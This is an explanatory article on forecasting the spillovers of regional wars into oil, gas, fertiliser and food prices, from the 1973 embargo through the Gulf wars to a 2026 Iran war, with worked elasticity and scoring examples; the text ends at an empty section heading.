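# Forecasting How Regional Wars Affect Energy and Food Markets, from 1973 to 2026

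## How a regional war raises fuel and food prices, and how forecasts of this are scored

Forecasting the economic effects of a regional war means estimating how a conflict between a few states will change prices, output and access to food elsewhere. Economic effects on countries that are not fighting are called spillovers. Much of the spillover comes through energy and food, because a few regions export a large share of the world's oil, gas, fertiliser and grain, and many of those exports pass through chokepoints, which are narrow passages such as the Strait of Hormuz at the mouth of the Persian Gulf. Central banks, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank, commodity traders and academic economists make these forecasts, and online crowds and AI systems have recently started to as well. Most of the evidence for checking the forecasts comes from five wars: the Arab-Israeli war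 of 1973, Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and the war that the United States and Israel began with Iran on 28 February 2026.

### One lost cargo

If the Strait of Hormuz closes before a supertanker can load two million barrels of crude in the Gulf and sail, the producer has to store that oil. Once the onshore tanks are full, the wells have to stop. *What the closure of the Strait of Hormuz means* (Kilian, Plante and Richter, 2026) explains that Iraq and Kuwait began cutting output in early March 2026 for this reason. For the rest of the world, a blocked export therefore amounts to lost production.

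When a war cuts oil shipments from the Gulf, refineries keep receiving oil for weeks, because tankers that left earlier take four to six weeks to reach the main markets (Krugman, writing during the war in *The Oil Crisis is About to Get Physical*). Prices rise much sooner. Traders bid for later deliveries, firms build up stocks, and the price takes on a risk premium, the part that reflects fear of a future loss of supply. This fear lowers economic output even if the loss never comes. Kilian, Plante and Richter (2024), in *Geopolitical Oil Price Risk and Economic Fluctuations*, calculate that a rise of 20 percentage points in the probability of a 5 per cent production shortfall lowers output by 0.12 per cent.

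Saudi Arabia can reroute some of the stranded oil by pumping about 4 million extra barrels a day across the country to Yanbu, on the Red Sea. Tankers bound for Asia must then sail south past Yemen, within range of the Houthi militia. The northern route through the Suez Canal limits the size of the ship and leads towards Europe, where the need is smaller. The detour also becomes more expensive as more ships use it and attacks spread. In September, Saul (2026) reported in *Saudi Oil Export Strategy Hits New Hurdle* that the cost of insuring a tanker loaded at Saudi Arabia's main Red Sea port had tripled within weeks. By then, insurers were charging as much as 10 per cent of a ship's value in the highest-risk waters, according to Urosevic (2026) in *Barrel of oil now carries up to $8 in war risk insurance*. For a supertanker worth $140 million and carrying two million barrels, that is $14 million,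 or $7 a barrel, which agrees with the $7 to $8 that Urosevic quotes from David Osler of the shipping newspaper Lloyd's List.

Meanwhile the refinery has to outbid other buyers for a replacement, and the price rises most for oil that can arrive quickly. In April 2026 Forties, a North Sea crude produced near European refineries, traded 50 per cent above the usual benchmarks, according to Econofact's *Supply Disruptions and Energy Security* (2026). Qatar also ships about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas through the same strait, and when those cargoes stop, Asian and European buyers compete for the rest.

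When crude oil prices rise, so do prices for the diesel that farmers burn in tractors and hauliers in lorries. Gas prices also affect farmers because gas is the main ingredient of nitrogen fertiliser. The International Food Policy Research Institute's *Who's afraid of high fertilizer prices?* finds that a 1 per cent rise in the gas price is associated with a 0.86 per cent rise in fertiliser prices. This comes from a simple regression of one price on the other, so it doesn't show how much of the relationship is due to other causes. Gas shortages can also reduce fertiliser production directly. Fertiliser plants in India had to cut back after the Qatari cargoes stopped, according to Econofact.

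*Market Developments and Food Price Inflation Drivers*, by the IMF economists Bogmans, Pescatori and Prifti (2022), gives the best single set of estimates of how these shocks reach food prices. When a loss of supply raises the oil price by 10 per cent, cereal prices rise about 2 per cent after three to four quarters. When dearer gas raises the fertiliser price by 10 per cent, cereal prices do not change at first but are 7 per cent higher a quarter later. In the average country, about 30 per cent of a rise in food commodity prices reaches consumers, which takes ten to twelve months. This share, called pass-through, is higher in poorer countries, where raw ingredients make up more of the food bill. Crude oil also affects food prices through biofuel, which is made from some of the same crops. The World Bank (2026) reported that its price index for oils and meals rose 11 per cent over the first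 three months of the Iran war, and attributed part of the rise to demand for biodiesel.

Multiplying these figures gives a rough estimate of the combined effect. A 10 per cent rise in gas prices is associated with rises of 8.6 per cent in fertiliser prices, about 6 per cent in cereal prices and, if all food followed cereals, nearly 2 per cent in shop prices a little over a year later. Each factor comes from different data and has its own error, and most food prices do not follow cereal prices that closely.

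Fortune (2026) cites a rule of thumb from the consultancy Oxford Economics that each $10 rise in the price of oil lowers GDP by 0.1 per cent if it lasts about two months. For inflation, the effect depends more on circumstances. *Energy shocks and inflation* (Banerjee, De Fiore and colleagues, 2026), which uses a sample of 27 economies, finds that an oil supply shock can add more than twice as much to core inflation (inflation without food and energy) where people already expect inflation above the central bank's target. This difference is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

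### The four links

A forecast of a regional war's effects on fuel and food has to answer four questions, referred to below as the four links: how long the disruption will last, how much supply will be lost, how prices will respond, and what the consequences will be for economies and food access. Forecasters can get any one link right and the next one wrong.

Oil prices rose less in 2026 than the loss of supply might have suggested. *Energy shock* (Demuth, Manu and Stalla-Bourdillon, 2026), a post on the European Central Bank's blog, puts the loss at about 14 per cent of world oil supply, compared with 1 per cent after the invasion of Ukraine. Past experience implied a price rise of as much as 105 per cent, but prices peaked a little more than 50 per cent above their pre-war level. A forecaster who knew exactly how much oil would be lost could still have predicted a price rise twice as large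 as the actual one.

Fertiliser became very expensive in 2022, but world use fell only from 200 to 192 million tonnes, because crop prices had risen too and large farms could still afford it. Many observers had expected the high prices to shrink harvests around the world. In IFPRI's example of an American wheat grower, for every $100 of sales, revenue rose by $25 and the fertiliser bill by $19.60. African farmers did not have this protection, and fertiliser use in Africa fell by 14 per cent. The global forecast failed at the fourth link, but a narrower one about African smallholders would have held up.

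Errors can also cancel, so someone who expects half the true supply loss and twice the true price response will forecast the right price but deserve little credit for it. Greater danger also doesn't always raise prices. In *Iran Intensifies Hormuz Tanker Attacks Just as Oil Prices Slide*, Longley, Soon and MacDonald (2026) described attacks intensifying in November 2026 while a flood of supply pushed prices down.

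### From volume to price: the elasticity rule

Between the second link and the third stands a piece of arithmetic that nearly every forecaster uses in some form. A short-run elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity that buyers demand or producers supply, within months, when the price changes by 1 per cent. Write the demand elasticity as *d* and the supply elasticity as *s*, both as positive numbers, and suppose a war removes *L* per cent of supply. The price must now rise until the gap closes. A rise of *p* per cent cuts demand by *d* × *p* per cent and draws out *s* × *p* per cent more from producers elsewhere, so the market clears when (*d* + *s*) × *p* = *L*. Rearranged:

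price rise ≈ share of supply lost ÷ (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

If a war removes 5 per cent of supply and the elasticities of supply and demand, in absolute value, add up to 0.25, the price rises by 20 per cent. If they add up to 0.05, it rises by 100 per cent. The two markets would be hard to tell apart on a graph of ordinary months, although only the larger rise would be a crisis.

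Economists' estimates do vary by about that much. Caldara, Cavallo and Iacoviello (2019), in *Oil price elasticities and oil price fluctuations*, measured how each country's production and consumption responded when output collapsed elsewhere, and estimated both elasticities at 0.08. They then fitted these to a structural VAR, a statistical model of several time series that separates supply shocks from demand shocks, and got 0.10 for supply and 0.14 for demand. Other economists assume that supply cannot respond at all in the short run, and one survey of demand estimates that Caldara and colleagues cite has an average of only 0.06. The lowest demand estimate comes from the war itself. Oxford Economics estimated that a 79 per cent rise in the price of Brent, the main international benchmark, had cut world demand by just 2.4 million barrels a day, an elasticity of about 0.03 (IntelliNews' *A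 long Iran war will lead to severe shortages, says Oxford Economics*).

| Estimate | Demand | Supply | Sum | Price rise after a 5% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caldara and colleagues, structural VAR | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 21% |
| Caldara and colleagues, country data | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 31% |
| Survey average, supply fixed | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 | 83% |
| Oxford Economics in 2026, supply fixed | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 | 167% |

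The lower rows need some care. Caldara and colleagues show that a forecaster cannot simply combine the lowest figure from each column. In monthly data from 1985 to 2015, a supply elasticity of zero fits only with a demand elasticity near 1, and a demand elasticity of 0.05 fits only with a supply elasticity near 0.5. This is a good argument against using the third row in normal times, but a weaker one for a closed strait, because the largest wartime loss in those years was about 6 per cent, in 1990. The 2026 figure has its own bias, because price caps and fuel subsidies shielded many drivers from the full price increase.

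The rule also assumes that demand is a straight line, but real demand may curve. If the elasticities stay constant as the price rises, a 5 per cent loss raises the price by 23 per cent instead of 20 in the first case and by 179 per cent instead of 100 in the second. Early in the 2026 war the economist Robin Brooks argued that oil at $150 or $200 was unlikely. With an elasticity of 0.15, he wrote, losing half the Gulf's exports would raise the price by 60 to 70 per cent (Brooks, in *How high will oil prices go?*). Krugman thought $200 was a serious possibility. Both used elasticities between 0.1 and 0.2, but they differed over how much oil would stay trapped, with Krugman allowing for losses of up to 16 per cent of world supply. The rest of the difference comes from the shape of the curve. From Krugman's starting price of $65, a 16 per cent loss at an elasticity of 0.1 gives $169 on the straight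 line and about $370 on the curve.

### Buffers

The formula should use the supply loss that remains after buffers have offset part of it. One buffer is spare capacity, which is production that can start quickly to replace lost supply. Most of it belongs to members of the oil exporters' group OPEC, above all Saudi Arabia, so it helps a lot when war shuts one country's fields but little when war closes a passage that several of them share. Governments also hold strategic reserves. In March 2026 the members of the International Energy Agency (IEA) agreed to release 400 million barrels, and by May this was adding 2.5 million barrels a day, according to the IEA's *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026). Such a release takes about four months to reach the market in full. Substitution reduces demand for the scarce fuel, as when Asian power stations burn coal instead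 of gas. Grain markets have similar buffers, but the stocks available for export can be small.

A model published in FREE Policy Briefs (2026), a series from a network of economics institutes, in the first weeks of the war shows how much drawing on oil stocks can limit a price rise. Both of its scenarios begin with the Gulf losing 14.2 million barrels a day and oil at $75. If the world draws 5 million barrels a day from stocks, the net loss is 8.5 million and the price rises to $120. Without the draw, the net loss is 13.1 million and the price reaches $158. Both results imply the same demand elasticity, 0.2, so the $38 difference comes entirely from the stock draw. The IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) recorded that the world used up 410 million barrels of its stocks between the end of February and the end of July, so less would be left to offset a second loss of the same size.

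### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

A conditional forecast describes what follows if a stated event happens, while an unconditional forecast also accounts for the chance of that event. Kilian and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published a conditional forecast in March 2026. Their model starts with the strait closed through the second quarter and American crude at $98 a barrel. If the strait reopens after one quarter, the price falls to $68 in the third quarter. If it stays closed, the price is $115 in the third quarter and reaches $132 after three quarters of closure. They declined to project how long the closure would last.

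An unconditional forecast also needs a probability for each scenario. One of the paper's illustrations uses a 58 per cent chance that the strait is still closed in the third quarter. Weighting $115 and $68 by these odds gives an average of about $95, a price that appears in neither scenario. Newspapers tend to blur the distinction between conditional and unconditional forecasts. The World Bank's April projection that energy prices would rise 24 per cent in 2026 reads like an unconditional forecast, but it assumed that the worst of the disruption would be over by May (Daily Sabah's *World Bank sees 24% surge in energy prices in 2026* (2026)).

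If the strait reopens after one quarter, the $132 forecast cannot be judged against actual prices, because the closure it assumed did not happen. Critics can still check whether its elasticities matched what buyers did, or rerun the model with the actual closure. If the forecaster gave the scenario a probability, that can be scored too. A set of many scenarios without probabilities can be very useful for planning, but almost no outcome could show it to be wrong.

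### Keeping score

The usual benchmark for price forecasts is the no-change forecast, which predicts that the price will stay where it is today. It is harder to beat than it sounds, because today's price already reflects what traders expect. Suppose oil costs $80, a model predicts $110 in three months, and the price turns out to be $90. The model got the direction right but missed by $20, while the no-change forecast missed by $10. Because a single date proves little, researchers square the errors and average them over many dates, then divide the model's average by the benchmark's. A ratio below 1 means the model was more accurate than the benchmark. For the single date in this example, the ratio is 400 to 100, or 4.

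The score of an oil price forecast depends on which price series and starting date the scorer picks. Banerjee and colleagues measure Brent for immediate delivery from its lowest point in the sixty days before the Iran war and find a rise of more than 120 per cent. Demuth and colleagues measure from the eve of the war and find a peak rise of a little more than 50 per cent. A forecast that oil would double is right by the first measure and badly wrong by the second, so the scorer needs to fix the series and starting date beforehand.

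Forecasts of a war's effect on growth are harder to score, since nobody can observe what GDP would have been without the war. If a forecaster says that a war will reduce growth by 0.3 percentage points, others can check the claim only by using another model to estimate growth without the war.

Yes-or-no questions, such as whether a strait will reopen by a given date, are scored with the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. If a forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance that the strait reopens by June and it stays shut, the score is 0.8 squared, or 0.64. If the same forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance that oil passes $150 and it does not, the score is 0.09, which brings the average to 0.365. Answering 50 per cent to both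 questions would have given a better score of 0.25. But two questions are far too few to rank forecasters, because events with an 80 per cent chance fail to happen one time in five. A single war also yields few independent questions. If the strait stays shut, the forecasts of oil, freight and fertiliser prices that relied on its reopening are likely to be wrong together.

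## The 1973 oil embargo and the price forecasts of the decade after it

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Within three months the official price of Persian Gulf oil had almost quadrupled, and by early 1975 the United States was in its deepest recession since the 1930s. Hardly anyone outside the region had expected the attack, but several people had expected a large rise in oil prices. Others had argued in detail that prices would fall.

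### Cheap oil or a crisis

Most governments in the early 1970s planned for cheap oil. In the archives of ministries and state energy companies, the historian Madureira (2014) found forecasts that oil prices would rise in line with inflation or, at worst, 5 per cent a year faster. In 1971 dollars, that implied a crude price of $3 to $4.50 a barrel in 1985. The average OPEC price after the two oil shocks of the 1970s was about $10 in the same dollars.

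Planners took the risk of war seriously. The Arab oil embargo of 1967 had failed, but they assumed that another war would bring another embargo. A British working party thought it realistic to prepare for a six-month embargo, but settled on stocks of about three months because of the cost. It then found that the oil companies would not willingly pay even for those. British officials also hoped that large stocks would deter exporters from imposing an embargo, since most of them needed the revenue.

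Much of the theory behind this confidence came from M. A. Adelman, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the winter of 1972–73 he argued in the journal *Foreign Policy* that there was no shortage of oil and that the price was high because a group of governments kept it far above the cost of production. They did this mainly through an excise tax, which made up 89 cents of the $1.21 price of a barrel of Saudi Light in 1970 (Adelman 2009, *The first oil price explosion 1971-1974*). Since every company paid much the same tax, none could afford to sell below it, and the companies in effect collected revenue for the cartel. Adelman's conditional forecast was that if the exporting governments had to sell the oil themselves, they would undercut one another and prices would fall.

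James Akins, who ran the fuels and energy office at the US State Department, took the opposite side in *The Oil Crisis: This Time the Wolf Is Here*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in April 1973. He spoke Arabic and knew the Gulf governments well. As Madureira reconstructs his argument, these governments already earned nearly as much as they could spend at home, and inflation and a falling dollar were eroding their savings, so oil left in the ground kept its value better. Opinion in the Arab countries was also turning towards conserving the oil, and American support for Israel gave governments little reason to help Washington. Akins concluded that they would soon stop raising output to meet demand.

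Planners at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell reached nearly the same conclusion by another method. Pierre Wack and Ted Newland wrote scenarios, which are accounts of several possible futures. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) describes how they compared each exporting country's reserves with its ability to spend oil income productively. They found no country with plenty of both. By the oil companies' reasoning, Saudi Arabia would produce 20 million barrels a day by 1985, but that would bring in far more money than its government could use. Meanwhile, demand was growing faster every year. Japan's economy was expanding by 11 or 12 per cent a year and its oil consumption by about 20 per cent.

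To persuade Shell's managers, the planners also worked out what would have to happen for the oil business to carry on as before. Saudi Arabia would have to supply 24 million barrels a day, Africa 13 million, and Alaska and Canada 6 million. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding enough oil at 30 per cent in each producing region. If the regions were independent, the chance of finding enough in any given three would be under 3 per cent. The producers would also have to be willing to drain their fields to suit consumers. With no spare capacity, supply would have to continue without interruption by war or accident. Wack called this the "three-miracles" scenario.

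In September 1972 Shell's preferred scenarios put the disruption in 1975, when the price agreement that the companies had signed with the Gulf governments in Tehran was due for renegotiation. By 1973 the planners were certain of a sharp price rise and unsure only of its date and size. Their forecast that prices would rise rapidly in the 1970s whatever else happened was right, although the Harvard Business Review (2013) remarks, fairly for most of the scenarios, that Shell's scenario planning was never really about prediction. According to Madureira, Shell and Akins both expected about $5 a barrel by 1975 and $7 or $8 by 1985.

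Paul McCracken, chairman of President Nixon's Council of Economic Advisers, also gave a warning. He told oilmen in Dallas in 1970 that the United States should build up reserve capacity in case foreign supply failed (Time's *What Went Wrong*). He and the others who gave warnings expected a crisis to grow out of the oil market, with or without a war. Western analysts who studied the political risks listed renewed Arab-Israeli fighting as one of four possible triggers, but they missed Egypt's preparations for war, which Egypt had disguised as a large exercise.

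### The embargo in numbers

The United States began flying arms to Israel on 13 October. On 16 and 17 October, ministers from the Arab and Gulf producers met in Kuwait and raised the posted price, the reference price on which the companies paid tax, from about $3 to $5.12 a barrel. In one day, the price had reached the level that Akins and Shell had tentatively forecast for 1975. The ministers also cut production, with further cuts to follow each month, and banned sales to countries that they regarded as Israel's supporters. On 1 January 1974 the posted price rose again, to $11.65.

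The ban itself had little effect because traders could redirect cargoes, including some already at sea. The production cuts mattered much more. They removed about 5 million barrels a day, or about 8.6 per cent of world output of roughly 58 million, before other producers made up part of the loss.

The elasticity rule can account for the price rise only if the elasticities were very small. With the country-level estimates of Caldara and colleagues, where the two elasticities add up to 0.16, a loss of 8.6 per cent raises the price by 54 per cent, from $3 to about $4.60. Even a sum of 0.06 gives only about $7.30. To reach $11.65 on the straight-line rule, the sum has to be 0.03, which is what Oxford Economics estimated for 2026. Buyers in 1973 could have hardly responded to price, or $3 could have been well below the market price before the war. Much of the later argument about 1973 is over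 which of these explanations is true.

The war's own effect on supply is also uncertain because some of the oil that disappeared in October might not have been produced anyway. Saudi output had risen from 3.2 million barrels a day in January 1970 to 8.3 million in September 1973, and engineers had fallen behind with the water injection that keeps up pressure in the fields. Aramco, which ran the fields, had lowered its production forecasts before the war. Libya had cut its output from 3.7 to 2.9 million barrels a day in 1970, partly to protect its fields.

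The embargo on the United States ended in March 1974, after five months. The British working party's assumption of six months was close but of little use. Although stocks can cover a temporary gap, the price stayed high after the embargo ended. Adelman (1992), in *OPEC at High Noon 1974-1981*, notes that from early 1974 the producers could have pumped far more than they did. For more than a decade, they held back output to support the price.

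| Link | Adelman | Akins | Shell's planners | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Cartel would weaken once governments sold their own oil | Lasting change in producers' policy | Lasting change, from about 1975 | Five-month embargo, high prices until 1986 |
| Supply lost | No physical shortage | Producers stop raising output | Producers limit output for political reasons | Deliberate cuts of about 5 million barrels a day |
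| Price | Long-run decline | About $5 by 1975 | About $5 by 1975 | About $11 by the end of 1974 |
| Consequences | Oil money could unsettle the currency system | Little on recession or inflation | Slowdown and inflation, with no size attached | Recession and double-digit inflation |

Shell and Akins beat the no-change forecast. They missed the price of about $11 by $6, while a no-change forecast of $3 would have missed by $8, a ratio of squared errors of 0.56. But their forecasts were still much too low, and Madureira considers the size of the jump the one thing no one came close to guessing.

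Sources disagree about the last row of the table. Madureira holds that both Akins and Shell overlooked the effects on growth and inflation. Wack writes that Shell warned governments in 1972 about inflation and the balance of payments, and his chart of the 1973 scenarios includes an economic slowdown and higher inflation. He was defending his own work twelve years later, but the chart is specific enough to count in his favour. However, it puts no numbers on the slowdown, so a mild one would also have matched it. Shell's scenarios also had less influence than their later fame suggests. Wack estimates that no more than a third of Shell's main decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios.

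Adelman was right that the world was not running out of oil. He also forecast that if producer governments took over the companies' fields, they would compete the price down. The governments did take over the fields, but they did not compete the price down for another ten years.

### Inflation and recession in 1974 and 1975

American real GNP fell 2.1 per cent from 1973 to 1974, by far the largest of four annual declines since the mid-1940s (Okun (1975), *A Postmortem of the 1974 Recession*). Forecasters across the profession had expected the economy to keep growing, even though they made their forecasts for 1974 between November 1973 and January 1974, when the embargo was already in force. *On the Accuracy and Properties of Recent Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Zarnowitz (1978)) compared the annual forecasts of the President's economic advisers, two large econometric models and several surveys,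 and found that their forecasts of real growth were least accurate for 1974.

Stephen McNees, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, tracked the accuracy of these forecasts for decades. In 1992 he found that the underestimates of consumer price inflation in 1973–75 and 1978–80 were by far the largest in his twenty-year record. Forecasters in 1974 also misread the recession. Wack quotes McNees's judgment that they took it for an "energy spasm", a brief interruption that would end when oil started flowing again.

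For the four quarters to the end of 1974, the median of five leading year-ahead forecasts of the American economy was 4.1 percentage points too high on real growth and 4.5 points too low on inflation. These errors largely offset each other, so the median was wrong by only 0.3 points on total spending in current dollars. The forecasters predicted roughly how much money Americans would spend, but expected it to buy more goods at lower prices. Zarnowitz found the same offsetting errors in his annual data. For the four quarters to March 1975, the median growth forecast was 7 points too high, five times the average miss for the decade.

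*Forecasting the Economy with Mathematical Models* (Behravesh) reports that errors on prices and real GNP as much as tripled after mid-1973, and that forecasters who relied only on their models did worse on average than those who used judgement, alone or with a model. The comparison is weak evidence for judgement in general, because the models were built on data with no earlier oil shock of this size, while the people correcting them also followed the news. Forecasts improved during the recession. In November 1974 the median forecaster in the main quarterly survey expected output to fall for two more quarters and recover from the spring of 1975. Output fell more than forecast in the first quarter of 1975, but the recovery began that spring.

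### Grain prices rose before oil

Food prices were already rising fast when the embargo began, for reasons other than oil. After a poor harvest in 1972, the Soviet Union bought about a quarter of the American wheat crop. It spread the orders among several trading companies, none of which knew the total. India had a weak monsoon that year, and the anchovy catch off Peru, an important source of animal feed, collapsed. The dollar was also losing value, which made American grain cheaper for foreign buyers.

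American farmers received an average of $1.34 a bushel for the 1971 wheat crop and $3.95 for the 1973 crop. Wheat in Chicago reached about $5 in August 1973, two months before the war, and passed $6 the following February.

The US Department of Agriculture misjudged how the 1972 Soviet harvest failure would affect the grain market. For weeks after the Soviet purchases began, it kept paying exporters a subsidy that held the export price near $1.65 a bushel, which made sense only if it expected prices to stay low. Retail food prices rose about 14.5 per cent in 1973, more than twice what the department had forecast at the start of the year. After earlier bad harvests, the Soviet government had let its livestock herds shrink. In 1972 it imported feed instead, so the same kind of harvest failure took far more grain off the world market, while US government stocks were falling.

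Higher oil prices worsened the food crisis in 1974, when fuel and fertiliser became much more expensive for farmers. Poor importing countries had to pay more for both oil and grain. Bangladesh suffered a famine that year, although its more immediate causes were floods and the loss of farm work that followed. Food prices had begun to surge more than a year before the October war, so a forecaster who scored the food crisis as a spillover of the war would be wrongly attributing that surge to it.

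### Oil or money

The American economist James Hamilton gave the best-known argument that oil caused the recession. In *Oil and the Macroeconomy since World War II* (1983) he showed that the price of crude had risen sharply before all but one of the American recessions since the war, usually by about nine months. This might be a coincidence, or something else might drive both, so he tested whether earlier movements in output, prices, wages or money could have predicted the oil price rises. He found little sign that they could, and concluded that the oil shocks had contributed to at least some of the recessions.

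Robert Barsky and Lutz Kilian replied in *Do We Really Know that Oil Caused the Great Stagflation?* (2001) that central banks had created too much money after the fixed exchange rate system broke down in the early 1970s, and that the resulting boom pushed up the prices of most industrial raw materials. In their account, oil lagged behind because long-term agreements held its price down while demand soared, and its price jumped to catch up when those agreements collapsed in late 1973. Madureira, summarising their work, adds that oil did not rise much more than other industrial commodities that had no embargo. Barsky and Kilian attribute the recession that followed largely to the central banks' efforts to bring inflation back down.

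In a later paper, Adelman disagrees with both sides. He argues that there was no shortage, even a temporary one, and that producers raised the price in 1971 and 1972 by increasing taxes despite excess supply. In his view, the cartel learned by doing, and each successful increase encouraged a larger one. His account is hard to reconcile with the view that the price was catching up with excess demand, but his evidence of a surplus ends before 1973, when the world economy was booming.

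The forecast errors help to distinguish between these accounts. Over the four quarters to September 1973, before the war, inflation was more than 2 points above the median forecast. Forecasters also underestimated total spending by about 2 points in that period, which is what a boom fed by easy money would produce. In 1974 they forecast total spending correctly but misjudged how it would divide between output and prices, which suggests a loss of supply. Oil was one such loss, but expensive grain was another, and the end of American price controls in April 1974 let firms make price increases they had been holding back.

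A rough calculation suggests that the direct cost of imported oil was too small to explain the 4.5-point miss on inflation. The United States imported about 6 million barrels a day, so an extra $8 a barrel came to some $17.5 billion a year, or a little over 1 per cent of GNP. The miss was also measured on the GNP deflator, a price index that covers only goods and services produced at home and so leaves out the cost of imported oil. Oil could raise that index only indirectly, through the price of American oil and through wages and profit margins.

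The date of a forecast matters as much as the theory when scoring it. Forecasters who wrote in early 1974 already knew that oil cost $11.65 a barrel, so an error in the oil price cannot explain their misses. If Hamilton is right, they underestimated what a known price rise would do to the economy, which is an error at the fourth link. If Barsky and Kilian are right, much of the error came from misreading money and demand, which are outside the four links, and a perfect model of oil shocks would still have missed most of the inflation. The record from 1973 supports Barsky and Kilian more than the record from 1974 does. Economists have since built structural VARs for oil largely to separate these causes.

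### The price that was supposed to keep rising

Oil prices more than doubled again in 1979 and 1980, after the revolution in Iran. By then most forecasters had concluded from the events of 1973 that prices would keep rising through the 1980s. Prices reached about $35 a barrel, then fell, and in 1986 they halved within a few months. A forecast that the 1980 price would last would also have been too high, but by less than any forecast of a rise.

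Most of these forecasts came from models that treated OPEC as the supplier of whatever oil the rest of the world could not produce. Modellers estimated world demand from economic growth and prices, then subtracted production outside OPEC to get the demand for OPEC's oil. If that demand came close to OPEC's capacity, the model raised the price.

Small errors in forecasts of world oil demand and production outside OPEC become large errors in the forecast of OPEC's sales, which is the difference between them. Suppose a model forecasts world demand of 60 million barrels a day and production outside OPEC of 35 million, which leaves 25 million for OPEC. If demand turns out 8 per cent lower and outside production 10 per cent higher, OPEC sells only 16.7 million, a third less than forecast. If oil use moves in line with GNP, economic growth 1.5 points a year below forecast for six years is enough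 to cause that 8 per cent shortfall in demand.

The actual decline was larger. OPEC's output fell from about 31 million barrels a day in 1979 to under 17 million in 1985. Saudi Arabia made most of the cuts to defend the price, but it gave up in late 1985 and began to win back customers. There were warnings well before then. Wack reproduces a major oil company's 1978 forecast of world demand, made by a respected team with a large budget, and actual demand in 1984 was far outside its range.

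*Oil Price Forecasting in the 1980s* (Huntington, 1994) traces the errors in forecasts made in 1980 to three sources: assumptions about economic growth, assumptions about supply outside the cartel, and the way the models adjusted demand to price. The first two accounted for most of the gap between projected and actual prices up to 1986. After 1986, the models' treatment of demand also became a serious source of error.

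The growth assumption is the most revealing of the three. Growth was exogenous in these models, meaning that the modeller set it instead of having the model calculate it. Such a model can predict both very expensive oil and a thriving world economy because nothing in it links the two. The forecasters of 1974 had failed to see how expensive oil could slow growth, and the models of 1980 left little room for that effect.

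Adelman points out that the new oil came mostly from Alaska, Mexico and the North Sea, and argues that the price rise did not cause it. If he is right, a better estimate of the supply elasticity would not have corrected the forecasts, because the forecasters lacked knowledge of particular fields. Others attribute more of the new oil to higher prices, and they are probably right about the most expensive North Sea projects.

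Demand is the hardest part to model because it may not respond to price falls in the same way as to price rises. When oil is expensive, people insulate their houses and power companies replace oil-fired stations, and they do not undo this when oil becomes cheap again. A model that assumes a price fall will restore all the demand that an equal rise removed would therefore overestimate the recovery in demand after 1986. Huntington's finding fits this explanation, though errors in the assumed speed of adjustment could produce a similar result. RAND's *Forecast Models and Policy Analysis* examines the same failure by changing the assumptions in different models and comparing the effects on their forecasts.

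Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980. A war between two large Gulf exporters should have favoured the pessimists, and many oil companies built up stocks because they expected shortages. According to the introduction to Wack's article, Shell sold its surplus in 1981, before the glut became obvious and prices fell. The war did cut production, but buyers had overestimated how much the rest of the world would need to replace it.

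Even the accuracy of the early 1970s forecasts depends on the year chosen for the comparison. Wack's charts of producers' income are in constant 1970 dollars. If Shell's forecast of $7 to $8 for 1985 is in similar dollars, it was about a quarter below the actual price of $10, while the official European range of $3 to $4.50 was more than half below. In 1986 the price was down to a little over $5 in 1971 dollars, and the official range was closer than Shell's.

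Forecasters continued to predict rising prices after 1986. When oil prices rose moderately in 1989, many predicted large increases through the 1990s and another shock mid-decade. Kanovsky's *OPEC Ascendant* compared these warnings with the mistaken ones of the 1970s and argued that economic pressures would keep prices fairly stable. Before Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, both sides had based their forecasts on supply, demand and the strength of OPEC.

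## The Iraq wars of 1990–91 and 2003

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and within days the United Nations banned trade with both countries. The embargo took 4.3 million barrels a day off the market, about 6.5 per cent of world demand according to the Canada Energy Regulator (2020). West Texas Intermediate (WTI), the main American benchmark crude, cost $21.59 a barrel just before the invasion. It closed above $30 on 22 August for the first time in almost five years, Oil & Gas Journal's *OGJ Newsletter* (1990) reported, and peaked at $41.07 on 11 October.

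That was a rise of 90 per cent. The Canada Energy Regulator measures from June, when a barrel cost about $15, and gets 166 per cent, but part of that increase was unrelated to the war. Prices began to recover before the invasion because OPEC had agreed to enforce its production quotas more strictly, according to the *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (1990) from EIA, the statistics agency of the US Department of Energy.

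### Lost oil and the fear of losing more

Other producers replaced most of the missing oil within months. Saudi Arabia raised its output by 3.2 million barrels a day, and production also rose in Iran, Libya, Nigeria and the North Sea, where analysts had not expected much help, according to the Dallas Fed's *The Rise and Fall of Oil Prices* (1991). Oil & Gas Journal's *Oil Prices Plunge as Persian Gulf Crisis Eases* reported an IEA estimate, made during the crisis, that OPEC members had added 3.5 million barrels a day. World crude production still rose by 1.4 per cent in 1990 (Beck, 1991, *OPEC Hike Paces 1.4% Rise in 1990 World Crude Output*).

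Other producers replaced 3.5 million barrels a day, so the net loss was about 0.8 million barrels a day, or 1.2 per cent of world demand. If the elasticities of supply and demand add up to 0.16, as in the country data of Caldara and colleagues, this loss raises the price by about 8 per cent, to roughly $23. Even if other producers had replaced only half the oil by October, the same calculation gives about $26. Most of the gap between $26 and $41 was a risk premium, because traders feared that Iraq would attack or occupy the Saudi fields.

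Oil prices in 1991 support this reading. In the first half of that year, production in Iraq, Kuwait and the Neutral Zone that Kuwait shared with Saudi Arabia averaged 284,000 barrels a day, 5.05 million less than a year earlier, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Soviet Woes, Middle East Crisis Cut First Half World Crude Oil Production*. The loss was larger than the one the embargo had caused in August 1990, since retreating Iraqi troops had set fire to Kuwait's wells. Yet oil cost around $20 a barrel, because buyers no longer expected to lose Saudi oil as well.

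### Forecasts for a war

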